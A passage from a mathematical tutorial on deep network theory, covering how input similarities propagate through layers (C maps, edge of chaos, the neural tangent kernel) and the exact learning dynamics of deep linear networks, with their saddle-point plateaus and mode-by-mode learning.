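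A small angle between two signals shrinks slowly in a ReLU network. Each layer reduces an angle $\theta$ by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so after $L$ layers, for large $L$, the angle is roughly $3\pi/L$. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018) likewise note, in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, that similarities in ReLU networks approach 1 polynomially rather than exponentially, a result they credit to Hayou and colleagues. This slow convergence is still enough to ruin a network of 100 layers. In a linear network with Gaussian weights, by contrast, two perpendicular inputs draw together only because the width is finite. After 100 layers of 10,000 units each, they are typically still more than 80 degrees apart.

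The error function, erf, has an S-shaped curve similar to that of tanh, and its maps also have closed forms:

$$Q(q) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q}{1+2q}, \qquad C(c) = \frac{2}{\pi\,Q(q)}\arcsin\frac{2cq}{1+2q}.$$

At $q = 1$, a plot of this C map looks almost identical to the diagonal. But the small deviations add up over many layers and push similarities towards 0, so inputs that were almost the same become nearly perpendicular. Starting from $q = 1$ and a similarity of 0.9, applying the two formulas repeatedly gives a similarity of about 0.75 after 50 layers, 0.44 after 150 and 0.03 after 500.

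### Why one value attracts nearly all similarities

Both examples follow a general rule, which Martens and colleagues show by adapting a proof from Daniely and colleagues. If every layer has the same C map, and this map is not the identity, then all similarities strictly between −1 and 1 approach a single value $c^*$ between 0 and 1 as depth grows.

This follows from the power series of $C$. Its coefficients are never negative, so the curve of $C$ rises and bends upward between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1, so the curve ends at (1, 1). Every similarity stays unchanged only if the curve coincides with the diagonal. Otherwise, if the slope at (1, 1) is at most 1, the rest of the curve lies above the diagonal, so every layer raises the similarity and $c^* = 1$. If the slope there is greater than 1, the curve dips below the diagonal just before (1, 1), so it must meet the diagonal at some lower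 value, and similarities converge to that value from both sides. A slightly longer argument covers negative similarities. Convergence is exponential unless the slope at 1 is exactly 1, as it is for the ReLU.

The slope at 1 also has a meaning for gradients. It is the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two almost identical signals of equal length, measured relative to that length. If the length has settled to a constant value, this is the same as the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, write this factor, for weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, as

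$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\,[\phi'(u)^2].$$

The network is in the ordered phase if $\chi$ is below 1, where all inputs converge and gradients vanish, and in the chaotic phase if $\chi$ is above 1, where even very similar inputs separate and gradients explode. The edge of chaos is the set of weight and bias variances for which $\chi = 1$. The erf network above is slightly on the chaotic side, because its mean squared activation settles at about 0.14, where the slope of the C map at 1 is about 1.02.

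A linear network has $\chi = \sigma_w^2$, but without biases the slope of its C map is always 1, because normalizing $C$ divides out the change in length. Changing $\sigma_w^2$ therefore makes the network's signals and gradients vanish or explode without changing the angles.

### What a flat map does to training

A C map that sends nearly all similarities to one value, $c^*$, makes it hard to infer from the network's outputs how similar its inputs were. Martens and colleagues describe what happens when a block of layers has such a map. If $c^* = 1$, the block is nearly a constant function. Layers after it receive almost the same signal for every input and can learn little more than a constant prediction. For layers before it, gradients are either tiny or vary wildly between similar inputs. If $c^*$ is less than 1, the block sends almost any two inputs to outputs at the same relative distance,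 $\sqrt{2(1-c^*)}$. Later layers may still be able to memorize the target for each training example, but the block's output for a new input is no closer to its outputs for similar training examples than to its outputs for any others.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes this argument more precise. It measures how far a gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a network $f$ with one output and parameters $\theta_i$, it is

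$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, if the weights are scaled suitably. For a squared loss, the vector $r$ of errors on the training examples then changes by a fixed rule at each step,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta\,\Theta)\, r_t,$$

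where $\Theta$ now stands for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\mu$ per step. The learning rate $\eta$ has to stay below $2/\mu_{\max}$, since otherwise the error along the top eigenvector would grow. The slowest part of the error therefore takes on the order of $\mu_{\max}/\mu_{\min}$ steps to disappear.

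If the network loses the information about how similar its inputs are, the kernel has nearly the same value for all pairs of different inputs. Suppose there are 1000 training examples and the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $\rho$ everywhere else. One eigenvalue is $1 + 999\rho$ and corresponds to the average error. The other 999 eigenvalues are all $1 - \rho$. If $\rho = 0.99$, the ratio of the large eigenvalue to the others is about 99,000, so the network quickly learns the average target and then needs roughly 100,000 steps to fit the differences between examples. If $\rho = 0$, all eigenvalues are equal and the network fits the training set quickly. But the kernel between a new input and every training example is also 0, so training doesn't change the network's output on new inputs. For any $\rho$ in between, training shifts the outputs for all new inputs by the same amount.

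Martens and colleagues also conclude from their own analysis of the kernel that a degenerate C map leads to very slow training, very poor generalization or both. They caution that real networks are usually too narrow for the theory to apply strictly, so they treat it as a rough analogy.

In a deep linear network, the kernel keeps the geometry of the data. Each weight matrix contributes the inner product of the two signals that enter it, multiplied by the inner product of the two gradients that come back to it. With orthogonal layers, and an output row of length 1, the signals keep the inner product of the inputs and the gradients have an inner product of 1. The kernel at the start of training is therefore

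$$\Theta(x, x') = L\, x^T x'.$$

For one layer the kernel would be $x^T x'$. Depth multiplies all its eigenvalues by $L$ and leaves their ratios unchanged. This agrees with the earlier result that the first step of an orthogonal network is $L$ times as long as that of a one-layer network. Data whose correlation matrix has very unequal eigenvalues will still be slow to fit, but no slower than with a single layer. At finite width the kernel changes as the weights move, so this comparison holds only near the start of training.

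### What an identity C map does not guarantee

An identity C map does not constrain the size of signals or gradients. If every layer of a linear network has a gain of 0.5, the C map is still the identity, but after 50 layers the signal is only about $9 \times 10^{-16}$ times as long as the input, and the weight gradients have shrunk by a similar factor. The angles are preserved only in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, the squared length of the signal becomes zero after about 75 layers, and the cosine similarity is then undefined. Combette and colleagues observed something similar in networks with a sine activation function and weights that were too small. The similarities persisted for a few dozen layers and then dropped to zero because of limited floating-point precision. Martens and colleagues therefore put separate conditions on the Q map, requiring both $Q(1)$ and the slope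 of $Q$ at 1 to equal 1.

The identity result also requires zero biases at the start of training. Pretorius and colleagues give recursions for variance and covariance that include random biases of variance $\sigma_b^2$. In the linear case, and without noise, they reduce to

$$q_{l} = \sigma_w^2\, q_{l-1} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad m_{l} = \sigma_w^2\, m_{l-1} + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $m = cq$ is the covariance of two inputs with the same $q$. Both inputs receive the same biases, so these add equally to the variance and the covariance and pull the similarity towards 1. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the similarity after $L$ layers is

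$$c_L = \frac{c_0 q_0 + L\sigma_b^2}{q_0 + L\sigma_b^2}.$$

If the starting variance $q_0$ is 1, the bias variance is 0.01 and the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ is 1, two uncorrelated inputs reach a similarity of 0.5 after 100 layers. With the same bias variance and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.9$, they reach 0.9997, because the original signals fade while every layer adds the same bias to both. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1.1$, the similarity levels off at 0.09, but the part of the variance that comes from the inputs grows to about 14,000 times its starting value.

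Such settings occur in practice. According to Combette and colleagues, PyTorch's default initialization gives sine networks a weight variance of $1/(3n)$ and a small bias variance of about $1/n$, which puts them in the ordered phase. In a linear network of width 512 with these variances, two uncorrelated inputs with $q_0 = 1$ would have a similarity of 0.99 after ten layers.

Random noise in the layers also breaks the identity. Dropout keeps each activation with probability $p$, sets the others to zero and enlarges the ones it keeps to compensate. Pretorius and colleagues analyze dropout in ReLU networks, but their recursions also cover the linear case. The noise multiplies the variance by $1/p$ but does not change the covariance of two inputs on average, since each input gets its own noise. If the weight variance is reduced to $p/n$ to keep the signal's length constant, the similarity after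 $L$ layers is $p^L c_0$. Dropping 10% of the activations in each of 100 layers reduces every similarity to less than 0.003% of its starting value, so even two passes of the same input give almost unrelated outputs.

In a linear network with square orthogonal weights, the C map is exactly the identity at any width. With Gaussian weights, it is the identity only in the limit of infinite width. At finite width, the similarity fluctuates from draw to draw, and the signals approach a common line over about $n$ layers, which causes rank collapse. In a nonlinear network, orthogonal weights follow the C map only approximately, and only if one draws them uniformly from all orthogonal matrices. Martens and colleagues warn that many common sampling procedures do not sample uniformly.

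For nonlinear networks, the known guarantees are much weaker. Martens and colleagues restate a theorem of Daniely and colleagues for Gaussian weights and smooth, bounded activation functions. For a given accuracy, it requires a width that grows at least as fast as $4^L$, where $L$ is the depth. For 20 layers this would be more than a trillion units. Martens and colleagues regard the bound as far too pessimistic. For ReLU networks, Daniely and colleagues proved that the width only has to grow with the square of the depth.

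The C map describes typical pairs of inputs, not every direction. At infinite width, Gaussian and orthogonal linear networks have the same identity C map, although only the orthogonal ones achieve dynamical isometry. The C map therefore cannot explain why the two trained at different speeds in the experiments of Saxe and colleagues.

Partly for this reason, Martens and colleagues call a well-behaved C map necessary but not sufficient for training. They point out that the C map depends only on the function each layer computes at initialization. Freezing every weight or reparameterizing the weights would completely change training but leave the C map the same. A nonlinear network can also have a nearly perfect C map because its activation functions are almost linear, which creates another problem. For deep linear networks with orthogonal weights, however, they find that the necessary condition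 also appears to be sufficient.

### Is "signal propagation" a clear idea?

Much of this research is called signal propagation. Pretorius and colleagues, following Schoenholz and colleagues, state its guiding principle that a network can be trained only if information about the inputs can travel forward through it and information about the gradients can travel backward. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, objects that signal propagation is not well defined and lacks meaning. He also calls the design rule "choose an architecture on the edge of chaos" ill-defined, and argues for quantities that can be computed for any network.

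Deep linear networks give the complaint some support, because whether a signal "propagates" through them depends on what one measures. A product of square Gaussian matrices is invertible with probability 1, so in a strict sense it loses no information about its input at any depth. But at a depth of 100, so many of its singular values are close to zero that no practical computation could recover the input.

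Martens and colleagues respond to the vagueness of earlier work by starting from kernels. They define the similarity of two inputs as a number measurable in any given network, and the C map as the limit of this number as the layers get wider. Theorems bound the difference between the measured value and the limit. This gives the C map a definition, though only under their assumptions about the weights and the architecture. It does not explain why similarity should matter for learning. Their argument for that relies on the NTK, and therefore on very wide networks.

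Philipp also objects that shifting the activations confounds their correlation, as happens in the linear network with biases. When the weights are orthogonal, the biases cancel in the difference between two signals, so the distance between the signals stays the same while their similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. The Jacobian is still orthogonal, so the gradients do not vanish.

But the shift does affect gradient descent. For 1000 mutually uncorrelated inputs with $q_0 = 1$, a depth of 100 and a bias variance of 0.01, the kernel computed from the weight gradients alone and divided by $n$ is about 149.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is about 500 times the others, whereas without biases all eigenvalues would be equal. The similarity of 0.5 therefore indicates that the average error will dominate training, although it is a poor measure of lost information here.

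### Tanh-like networks at the critical point

Some nonlinear networks come close to preserving similarities at any depth. Combette and colleagues study activation functions such as tanh and sine, which are bounded and nearly linear around zero. For these two functions, the critical point is a weight variance of $1/n$ with zero biases, where the edge of chaos meets the line of zero bias variance. At this point, signals shrink slowly towards zero with depth and stay in the nearly linear part of the activation function, so deeper layers act more and more like linear ones. The similarity of two inputs therefore converges to a value that depends on their initial similarity and, for inputs of moderate length, is close to it. The theorem about $c^*$ does not apply here because it assumes the same C map in every layer, whereas this C map gets closer to the identity as the signal shrinks.

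For tanh, the decay follows from the approximation $\tanh^2 u \approx u^2 - \tfrac23 u^4$, which holds for small $u$. A layer changes the mean squared activation from $q$ to about $q - 2q^2$, so after $l$ layers it is roughly $1/(2l)$. The squared slope of tanh is about $1 - 2u^2$, so the average squared singular value of the Jacobian of layer $l$ is about $1 - 2q = 1 - 1/l$. These factors approach 1 too slowly to keep their product from shrinking toward zero, and over all $L$ layers the product is proportional to $1/L$.

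The average squared singular value of the end-to-end Jacobian therefore falls as $1/L$, even if all weight matrices are orthogonal. Combette and colleagues conclude that dynamical isometry is impossible in these networks at large depth. A linear network with the same orthogonal weights would have dynamical isometry at any depth, so the shrinkage must come from the slopes of the activation function. This shrinkage is slower than exponential decay. With ten times as many layers, a typical backpropagated error vector ends up about a third as long. In a sine network with 256 layers of 256 units, the measured average followed the predicted $1/L$.

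Orthogonal weights still help, because they keep the relative spread of the squared singular values (the spread divided by the mean) constant with depth $L$, while with Gaussian weights it grows as $\sqrt{L}$. At finite width $n$, the relative error in similarities is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at any depth with orthogonal weights and of order $\sqrt{L/n}$ with Gaussian weights.

The decay of the Jacobian need not harm training. In the NTK of a tanh network, with the weights scaled so that the kernel has a limit at infinite width, the contribution of layer $l$ is the product of three factors: the size of the signal there, about $1/(2l)$; the factor for gradients backpropagated to it, about $l/L$; and the similarity of the two inputs there. The factors of $l$ cancel, so all deep layers contribute about equally, and their sum approaches half the final similarity, or the full final similarity for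 sine. Combette and colleagues prove that the kernel becomes exactly proportional to the final similarity at infinite depth, if the width goes to infinity first. In sine networks of width 256 with 128 orthogonal layers, the eigenvalues of the kernel and of the correlation matrix agreed almost perfectly.

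## The exact solution for a network with one hidden layer

The neural tangent kernel predicts training only while it stays roughly constant. In a linear network that starts from small weights, the kernel grows by orders of magnitude, so we have to track the weights themselves. Saxe and colleagues did this for a network with one hidden layer and found an exact formula for the whole course of training from certain starting weights. The formula gives the order in which the network learns the parts of a task and explains why the error can stay almost constant for a long time and then suddenly drop.

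### From weight matrices to modes

A network with one hidden layer has two weight matrices, and its output is $W_2W_1x$. The loss is again half the summed squared error. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the weights hardly change from one step to the next, and the number of steps $t$ can serve as a continuous time. With $\tau = 1/\eta$, the general gradient formula then gives two differential equations:

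$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx})\,W_1^T .$$

Each matrix appears in the other's equation, and the right-hand sides contain products of up to three weights. Such equations rarely have closed-form solutions.

Whitening the inputs simplifies them. This common preprocessing step makes the input components uncorrelated and equally strong, so that $\Sigma_{xx} = I$. The data then affect training only through $\Sigma_{yx}$, and the singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

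$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, p_\alpha q_\alpha^T .$$

Each piece, called a mode, links an input pattern, the unit vector $q_\alpha$, to an output pattern, the unit vector $p_\alpha$, with strength $s_\alpha$. The input patterns of different modes are perpendicular, and so are the output patterns.

In the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper on how people acquire concepts, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli use a small example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as petals for the rose. Each input vector has a single 1 that identifies the item, so the inputs are already white. If the targets are 1 for every property an item has and 0 otherwise, $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the table of seven properties by four items. Its singular values are $\sqrt7 \approx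 2.65$, $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, 1 and 1. The strongest mode contains what the four items have in common. The second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

To see what the network has learned about each mode, define

$$a_\alpha = W_1 q_\alpha, \qquad b_\alpha = W_2^T p_\alpha .$$

The vectors $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ each have one entry per hidden unit. The vector $a_\alpha$ is the hidden activity that input pattern $\alpha$ produces, and $b_\alpha$ lists how strongly each hidden unit drives output pattern $\alpha$. The dot product $a_\alpha \cdot b_\beta$ measures how strongly the whole network connects input pattern $\alpha$ to output pattern $\beta$. When the network fits the data as well as any matrix can, $a_\alpha \cdot b_\alpha = s_\alpha$ for every mode and $a_\alpha \cdot b_\beta = 0$ for every pair of different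 modes.

Multiplying the equation for $W_1$ by $q_\alpha$ gives

$$\tau \frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - a_\alpha \cdot b_\alpha)\, b_\alpha \;-\; \sum_{\gamma \neq \alpha} (a_\alpha \cdot b_\gamma)\, b_\gamma ,$$

and the equation for $b_\alpha$ is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The loss becomes

$$E = \tfrac12 \sum_\alpha (s_\alpha - a_\alpha \cdot b_\alpha)^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{\alpha \neq \beta} (a_\alpha \cdot b_\beta)^2 ,$$

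plus a constant for the part of the error that no linear map can remove.

### Cooperation within a mode, competition between modes

While $a_\alpha \cdot b_\alpha$ is below $s_\alpha$, the first term in the equation for $a_\alpha$ moves it in the direction of $b_\alpha$, and $b_\alpha$ likewise moves in the direction of $a_\alpha$. Both vectors get longer and turn towards each other, and the longer one is, the faster the other grows. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual amplification between layers the dynamical feedback principle, and argue that it also explains many phenomena in nonlinear networks.

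The second term makes different modes compete. If $a_\alpha$ has a component along $b_\gamma$, input pattern $\alpha$ partly drives the wrong output pattern, and the second term reduces this component. Over time, the vectors of different modes become perpendicular if there are enough hidden units to give each mode its own direction.

When there are too few hidden units, the strongest modes win. Suppose a network has two modes and a single hidden unit, which has learned the weaker mode, so that $a_2 = b_2 = \sqrt{s_2}$. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ are tiny but not zero, the equations give

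$$\tau \frac{d(a_1 + b_1)}{dt} \approx (s_1 - s_2)(a_1 + b_1).$$

Since $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, the stronger mode grows and replaces the weaker one in the hidden unit. If the unit has learned the stronger mode instead, the sign is reversed and any trace of the weaker mode dies out. Saxe and colleagues, building on work by Baldi and Hornik, state the general result. With $k$ hidden units and $r > k$ modes, there are $\binom{r}{k}$ ways to fill the hidden layer with modes, and only the one with the $k$ strongest modes is stable. All the other resting points are saddles, where the error still decreases in some direction, so the network has no poor local minima. With two hidden units, a network trained on the four items would learn their common properties and the difference between animals and plants, but would never learn to distinguish the canary from the salmon.

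### Two numbers per mode

The competition terms make the equations hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights. Decoupled initialization removes them. It sets $a_\alpha = a\,r_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha = b\,r_\alpha$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that can differ from mode to mode and the $r_\alpha$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden activity, one for each mode. All dot products between different modes are then zero. They also remain zero, because each vector changes only along its own $r_\alpha$. The modes evolve independently, and each one needs only two numbers:

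$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

Choosing such weights requires knowing the singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$, and finding them largely solves the task in advance. Decoupled initialization is therefore a tool for analysis, although its learning dynamics also approximate those from small random weights.

Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives the same right-hand side, $ab(s - ab)$. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ always grow at the same rate, and their difference never changes:

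$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(a^2 - b^2) = 0 .$$

Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry. Multiplying $a$ by any constant and dividing $b$ by the same constant leaves the product $ab$, and therefore the loss, unchanged. By Noether's theorem, such a symmetry implies a conserved quantity. On a plot of $b$ against $a$, each network moves along a hyperbola until it reaches the curve $ab = s$. The corresponding matrix, $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$, also stays constant during training, for any starting weights and any inputs. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) calls it the imbalance matrix.

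Gradient descent with finite steps conserves $a^2 - b^2$ only approximately. Each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2(s - ab)^2$, so an imbalance shrinks very slowly when the learning rate is small, and a network that starts with $a = b$ stays exactly balanced.

If the starting weights are small, $a = b$ is a reasonable assumption even when $a$ and $b$ differ at first, because the layers become nearly balanced during training. For example, if $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$ at the start, then $a^2 - b^2$ is 0.0024. By the time $ab$ has reached 3, both numbers are about 1.73 and differ by less than 0.001.

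### The sigmoid learning curve

The mode strength $u = ab$ measures how much of the mode the network has learned. The product rule gives

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u).$$

If $a = b$, then $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$, and the equation contains only $u$:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it approaches a limit. The factor $s - u$ is the remaining error. The factor $2u$ is the part of the neural tangent kernel that belongs to this mode, and it grows as the network learns, from 0.002 to 6 for a mode with $s = 3$ that starts at $u_0 = 0.001$.

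To solve the equation, separate the variables and use

$$\frac{1}{u(s-u)} = \frac1s\left(\frac1u + \frac{1}{s-u}\right).$$

Integrating from $u_0$ to a later value $u$ gives the time this takes:

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u\,(s - u_0)}{u_0\,(s - u)} .$$

Solving for $u$ gives the learning curve,

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0} .$$

If $u_0$ is much smaller than $s$, this is an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid. The mode first grows exponentially as $u_0e^{2st/\tau}$, which is hardly visible while $u$ is small. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If learning starts at a small strength $\epsilon$ and ends within $\epsilon$ of $s$, it takes a time of about

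$$\frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon} .$$

Apart from the logarithmic factor, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode, so stronger modes are learned first. The starting value $u_0$ matters much less, since making it a thousand times smaller delays a mode by only about $3.5\,\tau/s$.

The S shape depends on balanced layers. In general, $a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{c^2 + 4u^2}$, where $c = a^2 - b^2$ is the conserved difference. If one layer starts large and the other at zero, so that $|c|$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root is nearly constant and $u$ approaches $s$ exponentially from the start. With $s = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the network learns 90% of the mode in about a quarter of $\tau$.

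### Two modes from start to finish

The example task has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1. The network's strengths for these modes, $u_1$ and $u_2$, both start at $u_0 = 0.001$, and its error is $E = \tfrac12(3 - u_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - u_2)^2$. The last column of the table gives the error of a network without a hidden layer that has the same starting strengths and learning rate.

| Time $t/\tau$ | Strong mode $u_1$ | Weak mode $u_2$ | Error | Error without hidden layer |
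|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 4.94 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.052 | 0.45 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |

The strong mode reaches half its final strength at $1.33\,\tau$ and the weak mode at $3.45\,\tau$. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 1330 and 3450 steps. The error falls by only about 1% up to $0.5\,\tau$, but by four fifths between $1\,\tau$ and $1.5\,\tau$. It then falls slowly until the weak mode starts to grow rapidly.

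Smaller starting weights make the stages clearer. With $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, the error stays close to 5 until after $2\,\tau$, then drops and remains between 0.51 and 0.45 from about $3\,\tau$ to $5.4\,\tau$. The drops are no slower, because a mode takes $2.2\,\tau/s$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength whatever its starting value. Saxe and colleagues show in the *Supplementary Information* that the transition's share of the total training time therefore approaches zero as the starting weights do.

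Without a hidden layer, each mode follows $\tau\,du/dt = s - u$. Every mode approaches its target at the same rate, whatever its $s$, so there is no plateau and the modes are not learned one after another. But near the end of training, the remaining error in a mode shrinks as $e^{-2st/\tau}$ with a hidden layer and as $e^{-t/\tau}$ without one, and by $6\,\tau$ the network with the hidden layer has the lower error.

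The stages are visible only if the modes' strengths differ clearly. Modes with strengths 3 and 2.5 would reach their halfway points at $1.33\,\tau$ and $1.56\,\tau$, and the two drops would merge. Martin and colleagues prove that in very large networks with a continuous range of strengths, the staircase becomes a smooth curve as a threshold moves steadily down from the strongest modes to the weakest.

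Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, made the ordering precise. As the starting weights shrink toward zero, all learning times go to infinity, so they measured time in units that grow with the delay. If $u_0 = e^{-2\delta}$ and one unit of time is $\delta\tau$, then in the limit of large $\delta$ each learning curve becomes a step that jumps from zero to its final value at time $1/s$. Between jumps, the network computes the best approximation to the task that a matrix of its rank can achieve. They also proved this for discrete gradient steps, if the steps are small enough.

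### Why the error stalls

The plateau comes from a saddle point at zero. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero when $a$ and $b$ are both zero. For small weights, the loss of a single mode is approximately $\tfrac12 s^2 - s\,ab$, which falls along the line $a = b$ and rises along the line $a = -b$. Near the saddle, $a + b$ grows as $e^{st/\tau}$ while $a - b$ shrinks as $e^{-st/\tau}$. Small weights therefore escape eventually, unless $a = -b$ exactly, in which case they converge to the saddle.

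A network without a hidden layer has no saddle point, since its loss is bowl-shaped in the weights. In his lecture slides *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe plots the error against the weight of a single layer and sums up the effect of adding a hidden layer as "Depth introduces a saddle point".

The second plateau in the example has the same cause. After learning the strong mode, the network is near another saddle, where the weak mode is still zero. Martin and colleagues describe training from very small weights as a series of such saddles, where the end-to-end matrix contains only the modes learned so far. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the network leaves a saddle mainly along one mode. If the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$ and grow as $e^{st/\tau}$, then when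 the strongest mode's weights reach order 1, the next mode's are only of order $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. In the example, $\epsilon$ is about 0.03, and the weak mode's weights have by then reached about 0.1, which corresponds to a mode strength of 0.01.

On a plateau the gradient is small only because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, and that weight is small. This differs from the vanishing gradient in the chain of 100 weights, where each weight's gradient contained a product of 99 others. Making all starting weights ten times as large would make the initial gradient here about ten times as large, but it would multiply the product in the long chain by $10^{99}$. With $a = b$, the two layers also have equal gradients, so the signal does not fade on its way back to the first layer.

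For the strong mode in the example, the starting gradient is about a twentieth of its later peak. The gradient grows exponentially along with the weights, so the plateau ends without any change to the training method. Larger starting weights shorten the plateau. With $u_0 = 1$ instead of 0.001, the strong mode reaches 90% of its final strength after $0.48\,\tau$ instead of $1.70\,\tau$. The effects of small weights and many layers compound.

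One hidden layer and small weights are enough to produce a flat stretch in a learning curve, so a flat stretch is not evidence of saturated units, local minima or gradients that vanish across layers.

### What the solution assumes

The derivation requires squared error and plain gradient descent with small steps on the full training set. In the *Supplementary Information*, Saxe and colleagues require a learning rate $\eta$ far below $1/s_1$, where $s_1$ is the strength of the strongest mode. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. For a mode of strength $s$, the largest curvature at the solution $a = b = \sqrt{s}$ is $2s$, so the strongest mode limits $\eta$ to $1/s_1$. In the example with $s_1 = 3$, the limit is $\eta = 1/3$.

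Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, measured the effects of taking larger steps and computing each one from a random batch of examples. They trained 800 copies of a network with two units in each layer and two modes to learn, all from the same starting weights. The continuous-time equations predicted the average learning curve well for small steps or large batches, but poorly for large steps combined with small batches. Near each saddle, random differences between the copies grew along the directions in which the loss curves downward, then shrank once the network had learned the corresponding mode.

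The inputs do not have to be white, but the directions in which they vary must match the input patterns of the modes. If input pattern $\alpha$ has variance $\lambda_\alpha$, the equation for its strength becomes

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - \lambda u),$$

so the mode levels off at $s/\lambda$, but its early growth still depends only on $s$. A network trained to reproduce its inputs satisfies this condition exactly, because $\Sigma_{yx} = \Sigma_{xx}$ and therefore $s = \lambda$. All modes then end at a strength of 1, but the network learns the high-variance ones first. Gidel and colleagues extended the result to inputs that match the modes only approximately. For general inputs, Martin and colleagues warn that the order of learning may depend on the path the weights take.

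The formula also requires decoupled, balanced starting weights. Small random weights satisfy both conditions approximately, but weights that already contain substantial knowledge may not, and training can then proceed very differently. The formula describes how the network's fit to its training data converges to ordinary linear regression, but not how well that solution generalizes.

The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the Muon optimizer that sets all nonzero singular values of each update to 1. Under spectral gradient descent, $a$ and $b$ grow at the same constant speed in every mode, even when they are small, so there is no plateau at the saddle. A mode is fully learned when $a$ and $b$ reach $\sqrt{s}$, so the learning time is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$ instead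 of $1/s$. In the example, the network would finish learning the weak mode first.

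## How learning time changes as layers are added

A network with one hidden layer learns a mode of strength $s$ in a time of order $\tau/s$, apart from a factor logarithmic in the mode's starting strength. Adding layers makes the end-to-end matrix move further with each step, because more matrices change at once. But it also makes the loss curve more sharply, so gradient descent needs a smaller learning rate. Saxe and colleagues calculated both effects for decoupled starting weights and found that the factors of the depth $L$ cancel, leaving a delay that depends on each mode's starting strength.

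### One equation for every depth

Decoupled initialization extends to any number of matrices. The output singular vectors of each weight matrix have to match the input singular vectors of the next. The first matrix has to start from the input patterns $q_\alpha$, and the last has to end in the output patterns $p_\alpha$. The hidden layers may have different widths. With white inputs, each mode then evolves on its own and needs one number per matrix, $a_1, \dots, a_L$. Its loss is $\tfrac12(s - u)^2$ with $u = a_1a_2\cdots a_L$, and gradient descent gives

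$$\tau\frac{da_i}{dt} = (s-u)\prod_{j\neq i} a_j .$$

As with two matrices, the differences $a_i^2 - a_j^2$ stay constant, so numbers that start equal remain equal. If they all equal $a$, then $u = a^L$. By the product rule, $du/dt$ is a sum of $L$ equal terms $a^{L-1}\,da/dt$, and $da/dt$ contributes another factor of $a^{L-1}$:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = L\,a^{2L-2}(s-u) = L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

For $L = 1$ this is the equation of a network without a hidden layer, and for $L = 2$ it is the logistic equation. As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches 2:

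$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} \approx L\,u^2(s-u).$$

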